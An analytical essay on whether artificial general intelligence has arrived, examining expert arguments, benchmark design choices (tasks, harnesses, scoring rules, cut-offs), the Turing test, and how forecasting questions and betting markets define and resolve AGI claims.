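People may be able to recognise AGI's arrival only in retrospect. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema in 2023, predicted that people would look back on the language models of that time as the first true examples of AGI. It compared them to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that could follow sequences, loops and conditional instructions. Later computers were far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC was already general-purpose.

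Hindsight can provide both missing facts about what an old system could do and a settled use of the word for it. ENIAC is called the first computer largely because people later settled on what "computer" means. Konrad Zuse's Z3 ran programs in 1941, but it was electromechanical. Colossus, the British codebreaking machine, was electronic, but its builders designed it for one kind of job. ENIAC counts as the first if we require a computer to be both electronic and general-purpose. If later generations name a first AGI, their choice may similarly reflect which features they came to care about.

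People may never name a date for AGI's arrival. Willison (2026) quotes the novelist Robin Sloan, who believes that AGI is here but says, "When exactly it arrived, we'll never know". Those claims are consistent, since economists can also be sure that a recession is under way before they agree on its first month. If a system were far beyond the disputed cases, nobody would need hindsight to recognize it as AGI.

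### Is the clear case already here?

In February 2026, four academics argued in *Nature* that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. They informally defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. As Daily Nous reports, they accepted that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", but thought that we can recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans are generally intelligent and a pocket calculator isn't.

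Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains what they thought AGI does not require. It needn't be perfect, master every subject, work like a human brain or surpass human abilities. They sorted the evidence into three levels:

- Basic literacy and adequate conversation, enough to pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation.
- Expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields.
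- Revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans make.

They credited the best models with the first two. In a Turing test run by other researchers at their university, judges had taken GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

Philosophers disagreed in the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that, in his opinion, LLMs had reached human-level intelligence more than two years earlier, and the next reply was "No, of course not."

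Chen and his colleagues are right that a clear case doesn't need an exact boundary. But a system is a clear case only if it resembles the paradigm in the respects that matter, and their critics dispute which respects those are. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, noticed a tension between how Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence, by what humans can do, and their claim that demanding bodily skills is an anthropocentric bias. Their example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. They could answer that controlling a body is not a cognitive task, but then whether a system is a clear case would depend partly on which tasks count as cognitive.

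Some critics denied that the models performed well enough. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which success on benchmarks doesn't establish. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, whereas the models tended to answer confidently even when told that the evidence was uncertain.

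Chen and his colleagues expect machine intelligence to be alien, so they wouldn't count a difference in method alone against it. Misplaced confidence is a fault by any standard, though people have it too. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also objected that models struggled with long tasks, but that objection soon became outdated because Astra can work alone for long stretches.

Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, agrees with the commentary but calls the models' general intelligence "jagged", Toner's word for uneven progress. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects more to the question than to the answer, and criticizes the commentary for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same.

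Better performance would not have satisfied other critics. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that something is a mind because of what it does rather than what it is made of. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that language models behave as they do because engineers optimised them to predict text, and that this explanation is already sufficient. He says that to establish AGI, we would need evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

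That standard is peculiar, because the better engineers understood their machine, the less likely it would be to qualify. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people would seem to fail the standard too. Vannacci would probably answer that people need no such evidence, since our concept of intelligence comes from them. But it doesn't follow that explaining how a machine works shows that it isn't intelligent.

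The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) gave the most thorough rejection in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, where he finds three faults in the definition. It is circular, because "cognitive" tasks usually means tasks that require intelligence. It is too broad, because it covers mimicry as well as intelligence, just as "yellowish metal" covers pyrite as well as gold. And it lists things that intelligence makes possible, such as mathematics and science, rather than describing intelligence itself, which he takes to be the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

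The circularity objection is the weakest, because Chen and his colleagues rely on examples as well as a definition, and people could identify plenty of gold before they knew anything about atoms. But as Feser points out, pyrite fooled some of them.

Feser also compares AI to stage magic. We know a conjuror's tricks aren't real magic, however convincing they become, because he uses sleight of hand. Similarly, Feser argues that a computer responds to the physical properties of symbols, not their meanings, so improving the program only makes its imitation of intelligence more convincing.

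The comparison assumes what it needs to show. Magic by definition excludes ordinary physical methods, but it isn't obvious that intelligence does. Some imitations are also the real thing. A machine that perfectly imitates someone playing chess is playing chess, even though a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. One reader of Feser's blog asked how people come to grasp meanings if all they receive from one another is physical sounds and marks. Feser needs an answer that explains why a machine couldn't come to grasp meanings in the same way.

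Still, informed people had several reasons for denying that the models of early 2026 were generally intelligent, some of them about performance, so it is hard to call those models a clear case. Better systems could remove the objections about performance, but they would not persuade Feser, who would say the same about system 1,000 as he does about a chess program.

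## Can a set of benchmarks settle it?

Feser would reject any verdict based on performance, but most people in the dispute think performance is at least part of the answer, so benchmarks are an obvious place to look. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Every system is given the same tasks and receives a numerical score, which anyone can compare with a threshold.

### Five choices behind one verdict

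Before a test result can become "this system is an AGI", somebody has to choose:

- the tasks
- the people who set the standard
- the test conditions, such as time limits, tools and memory
- a rule for combining scores on different tasks
- a cut-off

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves the first three choices open. The other two arise as soon as a system takes more than one test. Each choice makes one part of "AGI" precise, and the question is exact only when all five have been made. If each choice had three reasonable options, and people could combine them freely, there would be 3⁵ = 243 exact questions, and a benchmark result would answer one of them.

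The choice of tasks alone can decide the result. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the exam's developers tested every submitted question on leading AI models and threw out the ones the models answered correctly. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempted questions remained, and experts picked the final set from those. At launch, the best model scored 8.3%. Much of that failure came from the filter, since the same models would have scored close to 100% if the developers had kept only the questions the models got right. The filter makes sense for a test meant to leave room for improvement, but it makes the score a poor guide to how models compare with people.

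Astra's results vary just as widely from test to test. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's figures of 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Someone could pick from these scores to argue either that AGI has arrived or that it hasn't.

"Human level" can also mean several things on the same test. Human experts score around 90% on Humanity's Last Exam in their own fields, but nobody is an expert in a hundred subjects, so no one would score 90% on the whole exam. The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's tests, have a similar problem. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the tests, states in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that humans can solve all the games. But the score also depends on how few moves a player needs, and OpenAI estimated from the records of play that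 the average human tester scored 48%. A system that scored 70% would be above human level by one standard and below it by the other. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point."

### Three systems and three winners

Suppose that everyone has agreed on the tasks, the people and the conditions, and that three systems then score as follows, out of 100:

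| | Reasoning | Mathematics | Language | Vision | Memory | Mean | Lowest score | Domains at 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 4 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 55 | 83 | 55 | 3 |

C has the highest mean score, B has the highest minimum score, and A reaches 80 in the most domains. So each system's maker could publish an honest comparison in which its own system came first.

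Adding a cut-off to these rankings gives a yes-or-no answer for each system. If an AGI needs a mean score of at least 82, only C qualifies. If it needs at least 70 in every domain, only B qualifies. If it needs at least 80 in four of the five domains, only A qualifies. All three rules sound reasonable, and nobody disputes the scores.

Even people who agree to use the mean have to decide how much each domain should count. If memory counts for half and the other four domains share the rest equally, A scores 65, B scores 75 and C scores 72.5, so B now has the highest mean.

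None of these systems passes all three rules, though one that scored 90 in every domain would.

### How much depends on luck?

A test contains only some of the tasks that it could have contained, so a system's score is partly a matter of luck. Suppose the cut-off is 90% and the test consists of 200 tasks that the tester has picked at random from a much larger collection. If a system's true success rate is *p*, the number of tasks is *n* and successes are independent of each other, the standard error, or typical size of the error in its score, is:

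- √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/200) ≈ 0.021

A system that would succeed on exactly 90% of the whole collection will therefore typically score about 2.1 percentage points too high or too low, and will pass about half the time. A system with a true rate of 88% will pass about one time in five, and one with a true rate of 92% will fail about one time in eight.

Repeated attempts make this worse. If the maker of the 90% system can run the test five times, with fresh tasks each time, and publish only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is about 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%.

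This problem differs from vagueness because the cut-off is exact and the tester just doesn't know which side of it the system is on. A longer test would usually help. With 3,600 tasks, the standard error falls to half a point, and both the 88% system and the 92% system will almost always get the right verdict. A system exactly on the cut-off would still pass about half the time, however many tasks the tester added.

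### The ten-part AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to turn a definition of AGI into a score. They break each of their ten domains into narrower abilities and assign points to them. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has ten points, of which four are for induction, two each for deduction and for understanding other people's mental states, and one each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules. A planning task might be to arrange a fortnight in three cities with only certain flights available. They published these results in October 2025:

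| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

On 19 August 2026, two weeks before Astra's launch, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models.

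Equal weights are less neutral than they look, because their effect depends on how the mind is divided into domains. Three of the ten domains concern memory, so memory gets 30% of the total. If we merged those three into one and weighted the resulting eight domains equally, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to about 65% without any change in what it can do.

A high total can also hide a weak domain. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storing memories. Its speed alone earns it nine points towards AGI, though Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90% overall and 0% for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total. They also compare the mind to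 an engine limited by its weakest component, but that comparison fits a rule based on the lowest score better than the addition they use.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati puts the mean and the lowest score at two points on one scale. For *n* domains with scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is:

- AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As p falls, strong domains compensate less for weak ones. Near p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. At p = −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. Starting from an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5, Fourati got 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. His own measure averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1, which gives GPT-5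 24% and GPT-4 7%.

The 16% should be read with care because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which makes its true geometric mean zero. Fourati avoided this by replacing the zero with a tiny positive number, and a number a hundred times smaller would have given about 10% instead. If GPT-5 scored 30% for memory storage, its ordinary mean would rise only from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would be about 54%. A company could therefore present the same improvement as slow progress or a huge leap, depending on which mean it reported.

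The definition requires a score of 100%, so taken literally it excludes a system that scores 99%. But the missing point could be for planning or for moving a mouse pointer, since each is worth one point. A grader can test pointer movement by asking the system to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds, and few people would refuse to call a system AGI only because it failed that test.

Many people would fall short of 100% too. Musical judgement and keeping a rhythm are worth a point each, so a tone-deaf professor would lose marks. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100% represents someone who has mastered every dimension they test, rather than an ordinary graduate. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-authored the AGI score, put the chance of a model scoring "above 95%" at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. He did not say that 95%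 would count as AGI, but his choice of target suggests that the last five points matter less than the definition implies.

Two graders might also disagree about whether a system has earned the hundredth point. Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task instead of a fixed list of questions, and expect people to produce their own estimates. They see this as a strength because graders can use the best tests available at the time, but it makes the score imprecise, even though the cut-off is exactly 100%.

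### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to work out the rules, the goal and a plan for an unfamiliar game by trying things, without instructions. Before the launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. Because this excludes the people who gave up, the baseline is harder to match than a typical tester's performance.

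A language model can't play on its own. It needs a harness, which is the software around a model during a test that manages its inputs, memory and tools. ARC Prize tested Astra with two of them. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the record when it gets too long, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Some of the results were:

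| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter's best run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

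OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% score and said that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling. Many news reports compared this score with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol had used the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

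OpenAI had already argued for different conditions in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI gains from higher scores, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also do badly, and OpenAI's customers use the model with these features switched on.

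ARC Prize has a good reply. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface, deciding for itself what to write down, and that only a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies. It now publishes both results because they measure different things. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues give another reason for caution about the adapter. They warn against mistaking a workaround for the missing ability, for example when a system uses a very long working record in place of lasting memory.

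The human testers worked under different conditions from those in either harness. They could remember their own reasoning, which the Standard harness doesn't allow, but they had no scratch pad, whereas Astra kept detailed notes in its own shorthand. There may be no conditions that are equally fair to a person and a language model, in which case somebody has to decide which differences matter.

Using the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still did not call it AGI. It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that reaching the top of the scale would not prove AGI, because the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. The consultancy Forrester used the same scores to support the opposite conclusion in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which judges Astra to be just over the threshold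 on two of the firm's own three criteria.

### The Turing test that a machine passed

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported the results of their Turing test, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person.

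A perfect imitation of a person would score 50%, because the judges could only guess. A much higher score suggests the judges had a mistaken idea of how people chat.

The result depended heavily on the test conditions. Jones and Bergen had told GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that instruction, judges picked it as the human only 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, although nobody considers ELIZA intelligent.

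A machine also does better on the test if it hides its strengths. If it multiplied two ten-digit numbers in a second, the judge would know at once that it was a machine. Five minutes of small talk reveal little about whether a system can plan a project or learn a trade, and nobody in the AGI dispute had promised to accept the judges' answer. The result didn't persuade people who thought AGI required more than adequate conversation. When the AGI Society assessed Astra, its only evidence for this test came from earlier GPT models.

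### Faulty, leaked and outgrown tests

Benchmarks contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair faults in real software, using automatic checks on their repairs. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of them had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems out of 500, so a system that solved every problem correctly could still lose about 16 percentage points. If someone had defined AGI as 90% on this benchmark, that system might never have qualified.

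OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This is called contamination, and it raises scores, whereas faulty checks lower them. A model that had memorised the accepted answers might pass even the broken checks, so a score above 84% could reflect contamination as much as skill. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that testers reword their questions or use similar new ones, because a system that has really learned a task should cope with a small change.

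In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. Corrections like this improve a test, but they also change what a score on it means. A prediction that a model would reach 90% on the original 50 problems does not mean the same thing for the new 43.

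Tests can also become too easy. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version in September 2026, then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A saturated test no longer distinguishes the best systems, so someone has to write a harder one. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is the third in its series. Some people see each replacement as moving the goalposts, a charge that a later section discusses.

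A test that stays the same for years gives comparable results, but it is more likely to leak and saturate. Revising the test keeps it useful for longer, but an unchanged system could then pass this year's version and fail next year's.

### When does a score carry over to "AGI"?

Defenders of benchmarks can accept all these problems and still have a strong case. "Fast runner" is a vague term, but we can still settle whether somebody ran a marathon in under three hours. If the organisers measure the course and time the runners, the answer is clear, has a date, and won't change when someone runs faster next year. Similarly, people will get a stable answer to their question if they fix the tasks, the comparison group, the harness, the scoring rule, the cut-off and, for the reason given above, the number of attempts before they test a system.

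Settling these things before the test also prevents people from choosing the rule that favours the system they like, which they could do after seeing the scores of A, B and C. Khoja and Hiscott defend the AGI score along these lines. They claim only that a precise definition lets forecasters argue about the same thing, not that the score captures what other people mean by AGI.

The marathon example also shows the risk of using the answer to one question as the answer to another. Nearly everyone would call a three-hour marathon runner fast over long distances, but her time is a poor guide to how she would do in a 100-metre sprint. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, written before the model's release, Marcus accuses AI enthusiasts of this kind of mistake, which he calls the fallacy of composition. He argues that excellence at some mathematics doesn't show that a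 system is excellent at everything. He thinks mathematics is a special case because software can check the answers and produce endless practice problems, which it can't do for military strategy.

The mistake is less serious if a system that is good at one task tends to be good at others. People's abilities do tend to go together, so an employer can learn something about an applicant's general ability from a short test. The same may be true of machines. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can go on to a much broader range of abilities. If he is right, a good enough test of language could stand in for many others. But GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing and none for storing memories, which suggests that a set of benchmarks would have to test the other abilities directly.

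Theories of vagueness imply a more general limit on what one benchmark can do. Suppose a test is a reasonable standard for AGI, and competent speakers could accept all five choices behind it.

- If a system passes, it meets at least one reasonable standard, so it is not a clear case of something that falls short of AGI.
- If it fails, there is at least one reasonable standard it doesn't meet, so it is not a clear case of AGI.

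Whether a system passes or fails a set of benchmarks, it may still be a borderline case of AGI. To show that it is a clear case, testers would have to vary the tasks, comparison group, conditions, scoring rule and cut-off within reason, and find that it still passed.

ARC-AGI-3 can't show that a system meets even one standard for AGI, because its makers don't offer it as one. They expect an AGI to succeed at it, but also to do much else. Whether Astra passes also depends on the choice of cut-off and harness. If the cut-off is 48%, OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, Astra's best runs pass with both harnesses, although the estimate comes from the public games and Astra's scores come from a separate set. At 90%, Astra passes with the Provider Adapter but fails with the Standard harness.

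## How do forecasting questions and betting markets decide?

Anyone betting on whether a model will pass a test needs to fix the cut-off score and the test harness before putting money down. Forecasters need the same precision because someone will later mark their predictions right or wrong, so they attach resolution criteria to each question, which are the written conditions for settling it.

Decision analysts check such criteria with the clairvoyance test, which they usually credit to Ronald Howard of Stanford University. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every future fact could answer it without asking what any of its words mean. "Will the thermometer at Heathrow reach 35°C on 1 August 2030?" passes, or very nearly does. "Will it be hot in London that day?" fails, because the clairvoyant could know the temperature of every street and still have to ask what temperature counts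 as hot.

"Will there be AGI by 2030?" fails the clairvoyance test badly. A clairvoyant who knew every task that every system will be able to do, and every job that people will lose to them, would still have to ask whether we meant paid work, a human range of abilities or speed of learning, and where the cut-off is. He would also have to ask whether a secret model counts and whether "by 2030" includes 2030 itself. An epistemicist could object that someone who knew everything would also know the hidden boundary of "AGI". But epistemicists agree that the person who pays out the winnings, who isn't clairvoyant, could never find it.

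The easiest way to pass the clairvoyant test is to replace "has AGI arrived?" with a question about something a clairvoyant could clearly foresee, such as a score on a named exam or a statement by a named person. Most forecasting questions about AGI use one of these substitutes.

### Four tests for "weakly general AI"

Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events and earn points for accuracy. Its best-known question about AGI, opened in January 2020, is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020). An early version was headlined *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, though its introduction included the caveat that AGI was hard to define precisely. The headline later changed from "AGI" to "weakly general AI", but the tests stayed the same, so the same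 event would have counted as the arrival of AGI under the first headline and of something weaker under the second.

In the early version, a single system has to do four things:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a chatbot that judges can't tell from a person in typed conversation.
- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are sentences with a pronoun that grammar alone can't settle, such as "Anna lent Beth a coat because she was cold". If we change "cold" to "generous", "she" becomes Anna.
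- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The criteria describe all this as easy for a typical college-educated person. That overstates what such a person can do, since only about a quarter of SAT takers reach the 75th percentile.

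The system must also be "unified", a requirement meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs merely tied together. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress aloud during the game.

The clairvoyant would still have to ask how often a machine must pass a Turing test to pass it "reliably", and whether Jones and Bergen's five-minute conversations were of the right type. The requirement that the system be unified would trouble him more. Suppose a language model can't play the game itself, but writes and trains a small program that can, and then describes the program's progress in fluent English. It isn't clear whether the model and the program count as one system or two.

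Metaculus provided two ways round such problems. The question can resolve without a demonstration if a system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it meets the criteria. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. Their vote gives a binding answer when the tests leave room for doubt. The clairvoyant could foresee that vote, but ordinary forecasters can't, so they are partly predicting how three people will interpret the word "unified".

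The question resolves to the day someone first publicly described the successful system and its capabilities, even if the judges approve it later. The judges could therefore announce in 2027 that the event took place in 2026, much as the American recession committee dates recessions after the fact.

### Why is the question still open?

Metaculus still listed the question as unresolved in a copy of the page made after mid-May 2026. By then many people thought AI had met most of the conditions. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, went through them on 14 February 2026 and found only the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* left, according to Blockchain News. An earlier blog post, whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, called the question "resolved in spirit" and also blamed the game for keeping it open.

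GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that's better at Montezuma's Revenge than humans* describes an earlier OpenAI program that found 22 of the game's 24 rooms, and occasionally all of them. But the program needed far more than 100 hours of practice, and it couldn't have taken the SAT. The condition is hard because the same system must learn the game quickly and also pass the other three tests. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market based on the Metaculus question, bet on "no" for these reasons.

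Mollick's count may be too generous about the SAT. Companies train their models on much of the public web, where practice papers are easy to find, and they don't usually publish a full list of their training data. A strict judge could say that nobody has shown that a recent model saw fewer than ten SAT exams. The limit made sense in 2020 as a guard against memorising, but few people now seem to care about it.

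An existing model might be able to meet the fourth condition. Astra can work out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, although *Montezuma's Revenge* also requires well-timed jumps. Someone would have to connect a model to the 1980s game, let it play for up to 100 hours and publish the result, but companies have little commercial reason to do this. So the question could stay open because nobody runs the test, even if a model could pass it.

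### Do the forecasts follow the machines or the wording?

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a median, the date by which they collectively give the event a 50% chance. Copies of its pages preserve several medians for the "weakly general" question and for a stricter one about the "first general AI system":

| When the copy was made | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
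| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| After mid-May 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The weaker question's median moved four and a half months later between the first copy and the last, while models improved a great deal. A median can move later just because time passes without the event happening, even if forecasters are no more pessimistic about AI. In August 2025, Metaculus' page for the 2020 question gave a 25% chance that the event would happen by 9 January 2026 and a 75% chance by 5 June 2030. The question had not resolved by the January date. A single forecaster who held those odds and learned nothing else would have to discard the first 25% and find the date that divides the remaining 75% in half. Her old forecast gave a 62.5% chance of the event by that date, which puts it between the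 old median, in April 2027, and June 2030. If she had spread her probability evenly over that period, her new median would be November 2028. The actual median was more than a year earlier, so forecasters seem to have become slightly more optimistic, allowing for the passage of time.

The stricter question is a better guide to whether wording matters. Between late October 2025 and the last copy, its median moved forward by about two years and seven months, while the weaker question's moved by six weeks. If forecasters had only revised their view of how fast AI was improving, we'd expect both dates to move substantially. The weaker question's date probably moved less because that question had come to depend on one Atari game, so better models no longer made much difference to it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because different people may have answered the two questions and some forecasts may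 have been months old.

Some people may also answer the headline question without reading the criteria. One voter in an online poll about AGI said he had looked only at the poll questions and used his own definition. If many voters did this, the median would combine forecasts of different events, even if the resolution criteria were carefully written.

### A model Ferrari

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* lists the stricter question's criteria as of March 2026. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can exchange images and audio as well as text. The judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human contestants. The system must also average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions that Hendrycks and other researchers compiled, and meet a programming requirement. Given a suitable robot body and written instructions, it must also assemble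 a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or an equivalent.

These tasks need only be possible for "at least some humans", whereas the weaker question's tasks were meant to be within reach of a typical graduate. Building the car is the most contentious requirement. Stephen Hawking could not have done it, and the question would stay open if a system excelled at desk work but couldn't control a robot.

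The stricter question also uses different tests, not just higher cut-offs. It has no Atari game, so a system could pass all its tests without ever having played *Montezuma's Revenge*. Under these criteria, the first general AI system could therefore arrive before the first weakly general one.

Some people think even these criteria are too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a tiny market that will pay according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that meets them AGI. Traders gave a 76% chance that he wouldn't, though so little play money is at stake that the figure means almost nothing. The creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop truly new abilities, might satisfy every condition. That worry is reasonable, because clear criteria can still describe a system that many competent speakers wouldn't call AGI.

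### Betting on an announcement

Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest prediction markets, let people bet real money. A typical share pays a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 13 cents suggests traders put the chance at about 13%. Their AGI contracts depend on what companies announce rather than on tests.

One Polymarket contract pays if OpenAI or an official representative announces by the end of 2026 that it has created an AGI. The main evidence is official information from the company, but "a consensus of credible reporting" also counts, according to the rules on Struct, a site that displays the trades. A Kalshi contract covers any company and runs until the end of March 2028. Octagon AI, which analyses such markets, says the company must officially announce AGI in specific, explicit words, and approved news outlets or a regulatory filing must report it.

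The title of Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* can also be misleading, because the contract pays if OpenAI *announces* that it has attained AGI. In April 2026 its traders put the chance of an announcement at 15% before 2027 and 44% before 2030. A company could announce AGI without having built it, or build it without announcing it. Under Kalshi's rule, even a minor firm's press release claiming AGI might settle the bet if the right newspapers reported it.

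The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, while traders on Manifold thought AGI was equally likely to arise before or after 2036. These figures are compatible because an announcement depends partly on a company's lawyers and publicists, not just on whether AGI has arrived. Some of those people could bet on the announcement themselves, and The Information describes companies scrambling to stop employees from trading on confidential plans.

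The prices are also less informative than they look. By June 2026, Polymarket's contract had attracted about 500 traders and $78,000, and some trades were worth little more than a dollar. Kalshi's price rose from 5% to 14% on 28 March 2026 and fell from 16% to 7% on 1 April. Octagon AI found no explanation for either move.

Brockman's remarks in September were a hard case for these contracts. As OpenAI's president he is plausibly an official representative, but he was giving a personal opinion, and Business Standard found no formal claim in the launch materials. Kalshi requires explicit words from the company, so the remarks probably don't qualify there. Polymarket's rule is slightly looser, and a trader holding "yes" shares could argue that a president who says "we're there" to a room of journalists has announced something. The remarks don't seem to have ended the betting. On 7 September,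 four days after the briefing, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still quoted odds on what OpenAI would announce before 2027.

An announcement contract therefore also has borderline cases, but they concern the word "announces". This makes the decision easier for the person who has to pay out, because she can read a transcript and decide whether Brockman was speaking for the company without deciding whether Astra is generally intelligent. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* objects that OpenAI's launch materials didn't show how Astra met the Charter's definition of AGI, but that wouldn't have mattered for these bets.

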